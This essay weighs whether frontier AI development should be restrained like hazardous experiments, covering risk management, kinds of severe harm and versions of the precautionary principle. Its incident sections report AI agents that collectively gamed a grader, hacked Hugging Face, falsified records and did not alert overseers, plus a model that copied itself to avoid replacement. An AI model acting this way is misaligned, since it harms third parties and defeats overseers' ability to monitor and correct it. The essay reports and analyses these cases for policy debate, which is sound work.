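# Should AI development be restrained as other sciences restrain experiments that could cause systemic and irreversible harm?

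## Background on risk management and frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, lead that work. Some scientists regard parts of it as an experiment on the whole world. They argue that developers should stop or slow down until they can show that the chance of systemic, irreversible or uncontrollable harm is acceptably small. Harm is systemic when it spreads through connected systems, irreversible when nobody can undo it in time to matter, and uncontrollable when the people who started it cannot stop it. Physicists, biologists and safety engineers already have rules for deciding when an experiment or a machine is too dangerous to go ahead. The dispute is over whether similar rules should apply to AI development.

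### The risk management cycle

Hazardous industries follow a procedure to decide whether something is safe enough. The details differ between standards, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) identifies five core stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Most standards also require monitoring and record-keeping throughout. The following example, which uses invented figures, is a chemical plant that stores chlorine in a tank near a town.

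In the planning stage, the company decides what to assess, which here includes the tank, its cooling system, and the town downwind. It also sets a risk criterion, such as a chance of no more than 1 in 100,000 per year that a leak kills someone in the town. It must set this limit before calculating the risk, because otherwise it could always choose a limit that the result meets. In the identification stage, the company lists what could go wrong. For example, the cooling could fail, causing pressure to build, and the relief valve that should release the pressure could stick shut.

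Risk analysis assigns numbers to the hazards on the list. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and an event tree works forwards from the accident to its possible outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. If the cooling fails once in ten years and the valve sticks one time in a hundred, the probability that the tank bursts is 1/10 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000 per year. If the water sprays that should catch the gas fail one time in ten, and the wind blows towards the town a quarter of the time, the chance of a deadly leak is 1 in 40,000 per year.

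In the evaluation step, the company compares that figure with the criterion and finds that the plant's risk is two and a half times the limit. It then moves to mitigation and fits a second relief valve. If the two valves failed independently, the risk would drop a hundredfold, to 1 in 4 million. But their failures are probably linked, because the valves come from the same maker and are exposed to the same corrosive air. If the second valve sticks one time in ten when the first has stuck, the risk is 1 in 400,000, which still meets the criterion. The plant can run, but its staff keep inspecting the valves, because the engineers would have to recalculate the risk if a valve stuck more often than they assumed.

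These standards define "risk" in two ways. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability of harm to people combined with the severity of that harm. Ziosi and colleagues prioritise the safety definition for frontier AI, and the argument about restraint makes little sense under the ISO 31000 definition.

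### Risk and uncertainty

The risk calculations for the chlorine tank work because industry has records of many valves. Decision theorists use "risk" in a narrow sense for cases where the probabilities are known, and "uncertainty" for cases where they are unknown or disputed. Frontier AI mostly involves uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume engineers can identify the ways a system might fail before it does. A general-purpose model works in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide the error, and produces its outputs by a process that nobody can read directly from its internals. Experts dispute both the scenarios for catastrophe and their probabilities.

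It is still possible to calculate something. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, splits the danger into four statements and asks experts for the probability of each:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately set such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its users did not intend.
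- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent the catastrophe.

The overall risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent.

The result depends heavily on the inputs, as two imaginary respondents show. A sceptic who answers 20%, 10%, 10% and 95% arrives at 0.19%, about 1 in 500. A pessimist who answers 80%, 90%, 50% and 50% arrives at 38%. Bengio advises people who do not know the true values to average the product over the answers, which here gives 19%, a hundred times the sceptic's figure and half the pessimist's. The average is a good input to a decision, but it mostly reflects the pessimist's answers, and there are no records like those for the valves with which to check who is nearer the truth.

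Bengio argues that some measures against such a danger do not depend on the exact form of the technology, such as licensing, audits and tests of what a system can do. He notes that rules on biological agents already work without naming every pathogen. He is responding to people who think preparation is a waste of effort, since nobody could have written aviation safety rules before the Wright brothers flew.

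### Why a training run resembles an experiment

Engineers design a chlorine tank part by part, whereas developers train a frontier model. They begin with a network containing an enormous quantity of adjustable numbers. A training program feeds it text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this over a large part of everything people have written. Later stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the program strengthens whatever led to a good score.

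Developers choose the data, the scoring and the amount of computation, but they do not write the rules by which the finished model answers. As Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), engineers "do not directly design the AI's behavior, only how it learns". They find out how the model behaves by testing it, and the tests sometimes reveal behavior that nobody asked for. In *Time*, Bengio described a model that learned it was due to be replaced and copied its code onto the computer where the new version was going to run. The researchers had set up that situation to see what the model would do, so the case is evidence that such behavior can arise, but much weaker evidence of how often it does.

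A large training run is an experiment in the sense that developers have to examine the trained model to learn the result. The comparison is imperfect, because developers can predict part of that result. Each model builds on earlier ones, and average performance follows trends that they can project. They are more often surprised by a particular ability or behavior. Their purpose also differs from a scientist's, since a training run is a step in making a product rather than a way to answer a question.

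A more serious difficulty is that a model in a closed data centre has not yet affected anyone. People are exposed when somebody gives it tools, a network connection or users, which would suggest restraining use but not training. Events in summer 2026 made that distinction harder to rely on. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, concealed what they were doing, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The comparison with an experiment therefore fits best when "the experiment" includes a new model's first work inside the company as well as the training run.

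### The position at the end of 2026

Frontier models now write software, do mathematics and research, use other programs as tools and work on one task for many hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the last of these by a "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. Progress is less clear on other tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the result and so provide the score that reinforcement learning needs. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according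 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI measures on its own internal work, and finds that the extrapolations were 33 times too long at an 80% success rate.

Much of the worry concerns recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a more capable one. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Bengio adds that this might happen fast because software is easy to copy. One AI as good as the best human AI researchers could be copied hundreds of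 thousands of times, and the copies could work without stopping, possibly all inside one company.

Part of that loop is already running. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November figures, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, show that this help is uneven. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and handled 79% of the checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of the complex programming for inference, the running of finished models. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

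The best outside estimate of the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) stresses the estimate's wide range, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

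None of this amounts to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Martin holds that if models become more capable than the people who train them, then "by definition" people have lost the ability to impose their will. That does not follow, since people often direct experts who know more than they do. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) is more careful, arguing that self-improvement is not dangerous in itself and that the fear is of self-improvement combined with missing human control and rogue agents. Nobody can yet say with much authority how likely that combination is. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that the field lacks even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

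### The argument for restraint

The case for holding back comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some steps in AI development could cause systemic, irreversible or uncontrollable harm.
2. Such steps should wait until developers have shown that the risk is below an agreed limit.
3. Nobody has shown this.
4. So those steps should wait.

The best-known version comes from Bengio's 2024 essay. He writes that if countries and companies had solved the problem of coordinating with one another, humanity could apply the precautionary principle and "avoid doing experiments anywhere with a non-trivial risk ...". The precautionary principle holds that lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against a grave threat, and Bengio defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task. People who quote the remark tend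 to omit the condition about coordination, which Bengio says has not been met because humanity is "not a single mind but billions of them". The passage describes what a coordinated world could do and leaves open what one company or government should do while the others carry on.

The usual objection to premise 1 is that the harm is speculative. Salvaggio calls recursive self-improvement a speculative concept and asks what the "self" in it is. Defenders need to show only that the harm could happen, but they must say which steps in AI development could cause it, because the premise is hard to believe if it covers every training run. If it covers only the steps that close the loop of self-improvement, someone must be able to tell them apart from routine development, a separate problem that Jackson takes up in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*.

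Critics of premise 2 say that waiting would delay cures and growth, and that a rule strict enough to stop AI would stop nearly everything else. The premise draws on a principle that Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, finds in every hazardous trade: the worse a possible failure, the less probable it must be before anyone may ignore it. This principle is not enough to establish premise 2, because it only covers when a danger deserves attention, and people can attend to a danger by watching it closely while they carry on. The case for waiting also depends on the harm being irreversible.

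One objection to Premise 3 is that some evidence of safety exists. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. The reviewers also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The evidence had been thinner six months earlier. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that showed little about the overall risk. The premise is therefore doubtful for some existing models, but much stronger for the more capable models that companies plan to build next, which no reviewer has been able to test.

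The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but one objection is that nobody is in a position to act on it. Martin describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, each unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage, even though their leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. Governments can make the same argument about rival countries.

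## Which harms count as systemic, irreversible or uncontrollable

The first premise of the argument for restraint applies to harms that are systemic, irreversible or uncontrollable, so any one of these properties is enough. Taken literally, this is far too broad. A private photograph leaking onto the internet is an irreversible harm, but nobody proposes halting a branch of science over it. The premise must also require the harm to be grave, because none of the three properties specifies how severe it is.

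The properties matter because people normally deal with accidents by confining the damage, stopping the cause and repairing what broke. Systemic harm is hard to confine, uncontrollable harm is hard to stop and irreversible harm is hard to repair. A society that loses one of these defences can still rely on the other two.

A harm can be systemic, irreversible or uncontrollable without being the other two. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. That harm was systemic, but the company withdrew the update within an hour and a half, and technicians restored the machines. A crew that demolishes a medieval chapel does irreversible harm, but only to that site, and the crew could stop at any moment. Someone who lights a grass fire on a small uninhabited island may be unable to put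 it out, but the fire cannot spread beyond the island, and the grass grows back.

### Systemic harm

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) distinguish systemic harm, which spreads, from localized harm, which stays where it began. Heart attacks are localized. They kill many people every year, but a single day could hardly account for 99% of the year's deaths, because one person's heart attack does not set off another's. Past records are a good guide to localized harm, and a miscalculation does limited damage. By contrast, a single pandemic or financial crisis can do more harm than all earlier ones combined.

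Taleb and colleagues also hold that analysts can tell whether a risk is systemic by tracing the connections along which harm could spread, even without knowing exactly what will go wrong. That would be useful for frontier AI, where nobody can list the possible failures in advance. But connections show only that harm could spread, and almost everything online is connected. Analysts must therefore also identify whatever would stop the spread, which Taleb and colleagues call circuit-breakers.

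Their contrast combines two properties, because the harm they describe both spreads and is irreversible. The financial crash of 2008, which they use as an example of a cascade, shows that harm can spread without being irreversible. Banks had grown more dependent on one another during decades of apparent calm, and when some failed, the shock spread around the world. Governments and central banks then intervened, and most economies eventually recovered.

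*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes how bank supervision changed after the 2008 crash. Regulators already checked whether each bank was sound. The new rules added a search for weaknesses that many banks share, because banks holding the same bad assets can fail together even if none of them owes the others anything. Mehta argues that AI governance still mostly checks one model at a time. A jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training) found for one company's agents may also work on similar agents elsewhere before any company has finished its own review, so a shared weakness counts as a connection between them.

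The EU's AI Act has a legal definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which *AI Act Documents* reproduces. It has several parts:

- The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
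- It must be able to propagate at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer through the companies that build on a model to their customers.

This meaning differs from the other two because it requires no cascade. A model that gives the same bad medical advice to ten million people has reach, even if no patient's injury causes another's. The general definition covers that case too, because the shared model spreads the fault to everyone who uses it, but it does not cover unrelated mistakes by ten million doctors.

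The legal definition is also narrower because it ties the risk to the most advanced capabilities. A report from the JRC, the European Commission's research service, proposes measuring reach by counting people, and applies this to risks such as bias, which matter once a model is widely used, whether or not its capabilities are at the frontier. It is not obvious how such a risk can also be specific to high-impact capabilities. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act has turned systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. Jackson and colleagues point out that developers following the Act's code of practice are expected to model systemic risk with "state of the art" methods, which the code does not define. To determine which models fall under the rules, the Act relies on the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure.

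Mehta offers a formula that combines computation with reach:

Effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computation used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R is its reach, each measured from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the industry. If two models have the same C and A, but one has a reach of 0.5 and the other, in a closed test environment, has a reach of 0.001, the second scores 500 times lower. Mehta considers this dangerous and sets a minimum R for very capable models, because their reach can grow quickly once someone connects them to other systems. Another reason for the minimum is that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents extended their own reach from inside a closed environment.

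### Irreversible harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein separates harm that nobody can undo, such as the extinction of a species, from harm that people could undo only at great cost, such as the poisoning of a large lake. He also points out that the literal sense of "irreversible" covers too much, because time runs in one direction and every act, even sleeping through an afternoon, is irreversible in a trivial way.

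An irreversible loss justifies a special rule only if it is serious and what was lost has no adequate substitute. A farmer who slaughters a cow loses that cow forever but can buy another, unless it was the last of its breed. Whether the loss can be replaced therefore depends on whether it is described as the loss of this cow, of one cow in a herd, or of a breed. People who want a harm to sound irreversible can always describe it narrowly enough to make it unique. A fairer test is to ask those who suffered the loss what they valued in what they lost, and whether any replacement would restore that.

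Whether harm is reversible also depends on how long recovery takes. A cleared forest may regrow over three centuries, too late to help the people who lived from it. Irreversible harm here means harm that nobody can undo, or that takes so much money, effort or time to undo that recovery is worthless to those affected. Irreversibility therefore comes in degrees, and an event can be irreversible for some citizens even if their country recovers. The definition also covers harm from holding back, such as the death of a patient whom an earlier cure would have saved.

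### Uncontrollable harm

Being unable to stop a process is different from being unable to repair its results. The demolition crew can stop work at any time, but they can't restore the chapel. The fire on the island does no permanent damage, even though the person there can't stop it. Someone who releases a deadly and contagious virus may be unable to stop its spread or repair the harm it causes.

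To stop a process in time, somebody has to notice what is happening, and the off switch has to work before the damage is done. Detection can succeed while shutdown fails, as happened at OpenAI on September 20, 2026, when an agent in training reached the internet, to which it should have had no access. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the same figure. People eventually stopped the agent, so the process was controllable, but only slowly.

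"Uncontrolled" is a weaker word than "uncontrollable". A process is uncontrolled if nobody is steering or stopping it, perhaps because nobody has noticed it. It is uncontrollable if people could not steer or stop it even if they tried. Loss of control in the strict sense requires the process to be uncontrollable.

### Five hard cases

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download and run the model. The developer cannot recall the copies or supervise their use, so the release is irreversible and uncontrollable. Whether it causes harm depends on what the model can do and who uses it, and some of its effects are good. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an example from the company's investigation of the attack on its systems in July 2026. The commercial models the company tried first refused to analyse the attackers'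 commands, because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers. The irreversibility of a release is a reason to examine a model carefully beforehand, but it does not settle whether to publish.

In an AI-assisted pandemic, someone uses a model to help make or spread a pathogen. The harm is systemic because the pathogen spreads from person to person. Those who release it cannot control its spread, although others may still contain it, as health authorities did with SARS in 2003. The deaths are irreversible, though society may recover within a few years. A pandemic can therefore be systemic, irreversible and uncontrollable without coming close to ending civilisation.

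Mass job loss is a less clear case. It would spread, because people without wages spend less and their neighbours' employers then lose customers. A country could reverse much of it with new jobs or new forms of income, but a recovery that takes fifteen years comes too late for a worker who was 55 at the start. Whether it can be controlled depends on who is trying to control it. One company that stops replacing staff with AI would hardly change the total number of jobs lost, but a government could slow the losses with taxes or labour law.

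Humans could lose influence gradually, with no single moment at which something goes wrong. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI risk, in which one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms build up and interact. She argues that manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and economic shocks can each leave a society less able to absorb further harm, until it collapses after a disturbance it would once have survived.

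*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems can fill those roles more cheaply, competition favours the organisations that use them, and the need for people shrinks. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies with that much wealth can influence the laws that might have restored citizens' influence. This could happen even if no AI system rebels and no developer makes a mistake.

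Voters might notice and pass laws while their votes still counted, and in its early stages the process looks both reversible and controllable. But each step may bring real benefits, and nobody knows where the point of no return lies or whether one exists. So far the case for this kind of harm rests on reasoning about incentives, with little direct observation. It also complicates the argument for restraint, which holds that certain steps in AI development should wait. If the harm comes from thousands of ordinary decisions to adopt AI, no single training run is the dangerous experiment, and a rule about training runs would not cover most of the process.

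Human extinction is literally irreversible. It is a case of ruin, a loss from which no recovery is possible. It is also systemic, because a harm confined to one place could not kill everyone. It would almost always be uncontrollable too, since people who could stop it would normally do so. The exception is a person or group that could stop it but wants everyone dead.

| Case | Systemic | Irreversible | Uncontrollable |
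|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing model weights | Depends on later use | The release is; its effects may not be | Yes, for the publisher |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Yes | Yes for the dead, less so for society | Usually, for whoever releases it |
| Mass job loss | Yes | For some workers | For single companies, probably not for governments |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Yes | Perhaps, past an unknown point | More so as it proceeds |
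| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Almost always |

### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do. It ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, closed environments that should have isolated them from the internet and from one another.

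OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings the tasks required by cheating, but they believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents then divided up the work of fooling the grader, and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators think the attack's main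 aim was to learn how the grader worked.

The agents gained nothing from the attack because OpenAI's version of the grader did not include the check they were trying to defeat, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

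The evidence about the damage comes from the two companies. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title as the joint report, notes that the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the compromise. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI describes a deeper intrusion, in which agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that four other services were also hit.

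The incident was uncontrolled because the people in charge did not know about it. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not grasp what that meant. Their repairs wiped the board by accident, and the agents rebuilt it within days. The attack on Hugging Face subsided after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and the investigators do not know why so many ended then. Other agents went on to break into OpenAI's own research systems. After a security alert on July 19, staff began stopping the test runs, and on July 20 they connected the activity with the attack on Hugging Face. The episode was not strictly uncontrollable, since the runs stopped once OpenAI acted.

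Most of the damage was reversible. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, and OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. The copied data are an exception, because nobody can be certain that every copy has been deleted. The outcome depended partly on what the agents chose to do. Axios describes one that refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using its illicit access. Many developers download models from Hugging Face, so tampering with those models could have turned a limited intrusion into a systemic one.

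The unauthorized internet access that preceded OpenAI's training pause in September was separate from the July swarm, which the company had shut down two months earlier. On September 20, an agent practising information searches sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that this was the first such case OpenAI had disclosed since it announced stronger sandboxes on August 18. OpenAI's case for the safety of that training run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company resumed training on October 1 (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026).

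Between the two events, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other unauthorized actions by its agents. Some did little harm. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki, and that OpenAI did not disclose the episode at the time. Kahn also reports that agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. That harm was small in scale but probably irreversible for the people in the pictures.

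### Whether these were ordinary security failures

One can read all this as a series of familiar mistakes. OpenAI lowered its safeguards, one team's warning did not reach another, and the sandboxes had security flaws. Companies have long had intrusions, and they recover by fixing the flaws and changing the passwords, as Hugging Face did. On this view, the remedy is better security, and slowing AI development would be an odd way to deal with flawed sandboxes.

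The account better explains how the agents got out than why they tried. OpenAI found that increasingly complex cheating had appeared during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it. Patching a security hole doesn't remove that tendency, so the next agent may find another hole, as one did in September. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

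In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, grants that no one was hurt in the incident and that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that a swarm with greater capabilities and similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also rejects the idea that the failure was specific to one company, and says that less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

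Amodei gives no calculation for the 6 to 12 months, and the forecast depends on how fast defences improve. Better models would help defenders too. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. But the July recovery depended on defenders being able to see what had happened, and the agents had already tried to hide it. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the agent records they evaluated. Agents can also do a lot before they are stopped. If the attackers' 17,000 events took about two days, a shutdown two and a half hours late would allow nearly 900 more.

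The botnet that Amodei describes would be systemic, and the word "persistent" suggests that people would struggle to stop it, but the harm would not be irreversible. The world can recover from a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars, at least if hospitals, power grids and water systems keep working. The harm would become irreversible only if the damage kept growing as AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards. The July incident is good evidence that agents will misbehave together and evade notice for weeks, but much weaker evidence that the damage would keep growing in this way.

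## The precautionary argument and the objection that it forbids everything

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with a grave danger when the evidence for it is incomplete, as it still is for the danger that AI agents could do irreparable harm. German lawmakers used an early form of the principle in the 1970s to act against forest damage and sea pollution before scientists had settled the causes. Treaties and EU law have since adopted it in many wordings. Much of the disagreement over whether it forbids everything arises because critics and defenders have different wordings in mind.

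### Five versions of the principle

The mildest well-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. It says that if damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures to prevent it. They may still delay for other reasons, including cost. Asbestos is a standard example of why people wanted such a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators often disregarded such dangers until scientists had proved the link with disease, by which time it was too late to prevent severe damage.

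About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It also requires an open, democratic process that examines all the alternatives. Unlike the Rio text, it does not require the harm to be serious or the precautions to be cost-effective.

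Cass Sunstein, who rejects the principle in its broad forms, defends a version for catastrophes. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, holds that when a catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gives three grounds:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, which is its size multiplied by its probability.
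- Politicians delay without good reason when the costs of a precaution fall now and the benefits come in the distant future.
- Sometimes nobody knows the probabilities.

Someone who uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis could accept the points about expected value and delay. Only the point about unknown probabilities requires a different kind of rule. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) adds a version of the precautionary principle for irreversible harm, under which regulators pay to keep the option of preventing the harm later.

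The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a rule for unknown probabilities in 2006. It builds on maximin, which tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor rule for general use. Suppose option A yields 7 or 6, depending on luck, and option B yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects A, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, and it does so even if bad luck is very unlikely. Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore allows maximin only under four conditions:

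- Nobody can know the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

For frontier AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy and comfortable person may care little about the gains from faster progress, but someone with a fatal illness may care a great deal. One reading of the condition is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Many people would put human extinction in that class, but few would include a large botnet.

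Gardiner's rule also depends on not knowing the probabilities. In *Philosophical Foundations for Worst-Case Arguments*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2023) distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on worst cases. One is ambiguity aversion, or deciding pessimistically because nobody can assign sharp probabilities, and the other is risk avoidance, or giving worse scenarios more weight even when the odds are known. Better forecasts of AI risk would weaken the case for caution based on ambiguity aversion, but a risk-avoidant person would stay cautious.

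Taleb and colleagues propose the strictest rule, that nobody should take an action that might severely harm the general public unless there is scientific near-certainty that it is safe. They limit this rule to extreme cases, in which the harm is systemic and could end in ruin. They leave everything else to "risk management", by which they mean weighing bounded gains and losses with known probabilities. Engineers use the term more broadly, to cover very severe hazards as well, for which they set a stricter limit.

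Taleb and colleagues treat nuclear power and genetically modified crops differently. They consider ordinary weighing of costs and benefits appropriate for nuclear power, because researchers have studied reactor accidents extensively and a modest number of reactors endangers only the surrounding region. They would severely limit modified crops, because these can breed with wild plants and spread. Farmers have grown such crops commercially since the mid-1990s without a global disaster, but Taleb and colleagues reply that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette does not make the game safe. That is true of a gun known to hold a bullet. But when a technology may be harmless, years without harm are some evidence that it is safe. A rule that gives this evidence no weight until the record is very long leaves developers almost no way to show that anything new is safe.

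These principles can be ranked by strength only roughly, because the Wingspread text covers far more activities than the rule of Taleb and colleagues but demands far less of each. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a critique of Gardiner, argues that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles by strength at all.

### The arithmetic of ruin

Taleb and colleagues base their rule on a result from the mathematics of gambling. Someone who takes a small risk of losing everything, survives, and keeps taking it will lose everything in the end. If the chance of ruin at each attempt is p, the chance of surviving one attempt is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin somewhere in the series is therefore:

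1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the total risk is about 1% after a hundred attempts, 9.5% after a thousand, 63% after ten thousand, and 95% after thirty thousand. No single attempt looks reckless, and the reason for allowing the first applies equally well to the next. A regulator who approves each attempt because its own risk is small can therefore approve a series that is almost certain to end in ruin.

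The formula assumes that the risk stays the same. If a developer starts with a risk of 1 in 10,000 and learns enough from each model to halve the risk of the next, the total risk never exceeds 1 in 5,000, however many models it builds. But if each model is more capable than the last and twice as dangerous, the chance that at least one causes the harm reaches 62% after thirteen models. Whether the risk is rising or falling can therefore matter more than its present size, and nobody has measured either for frontier AI.

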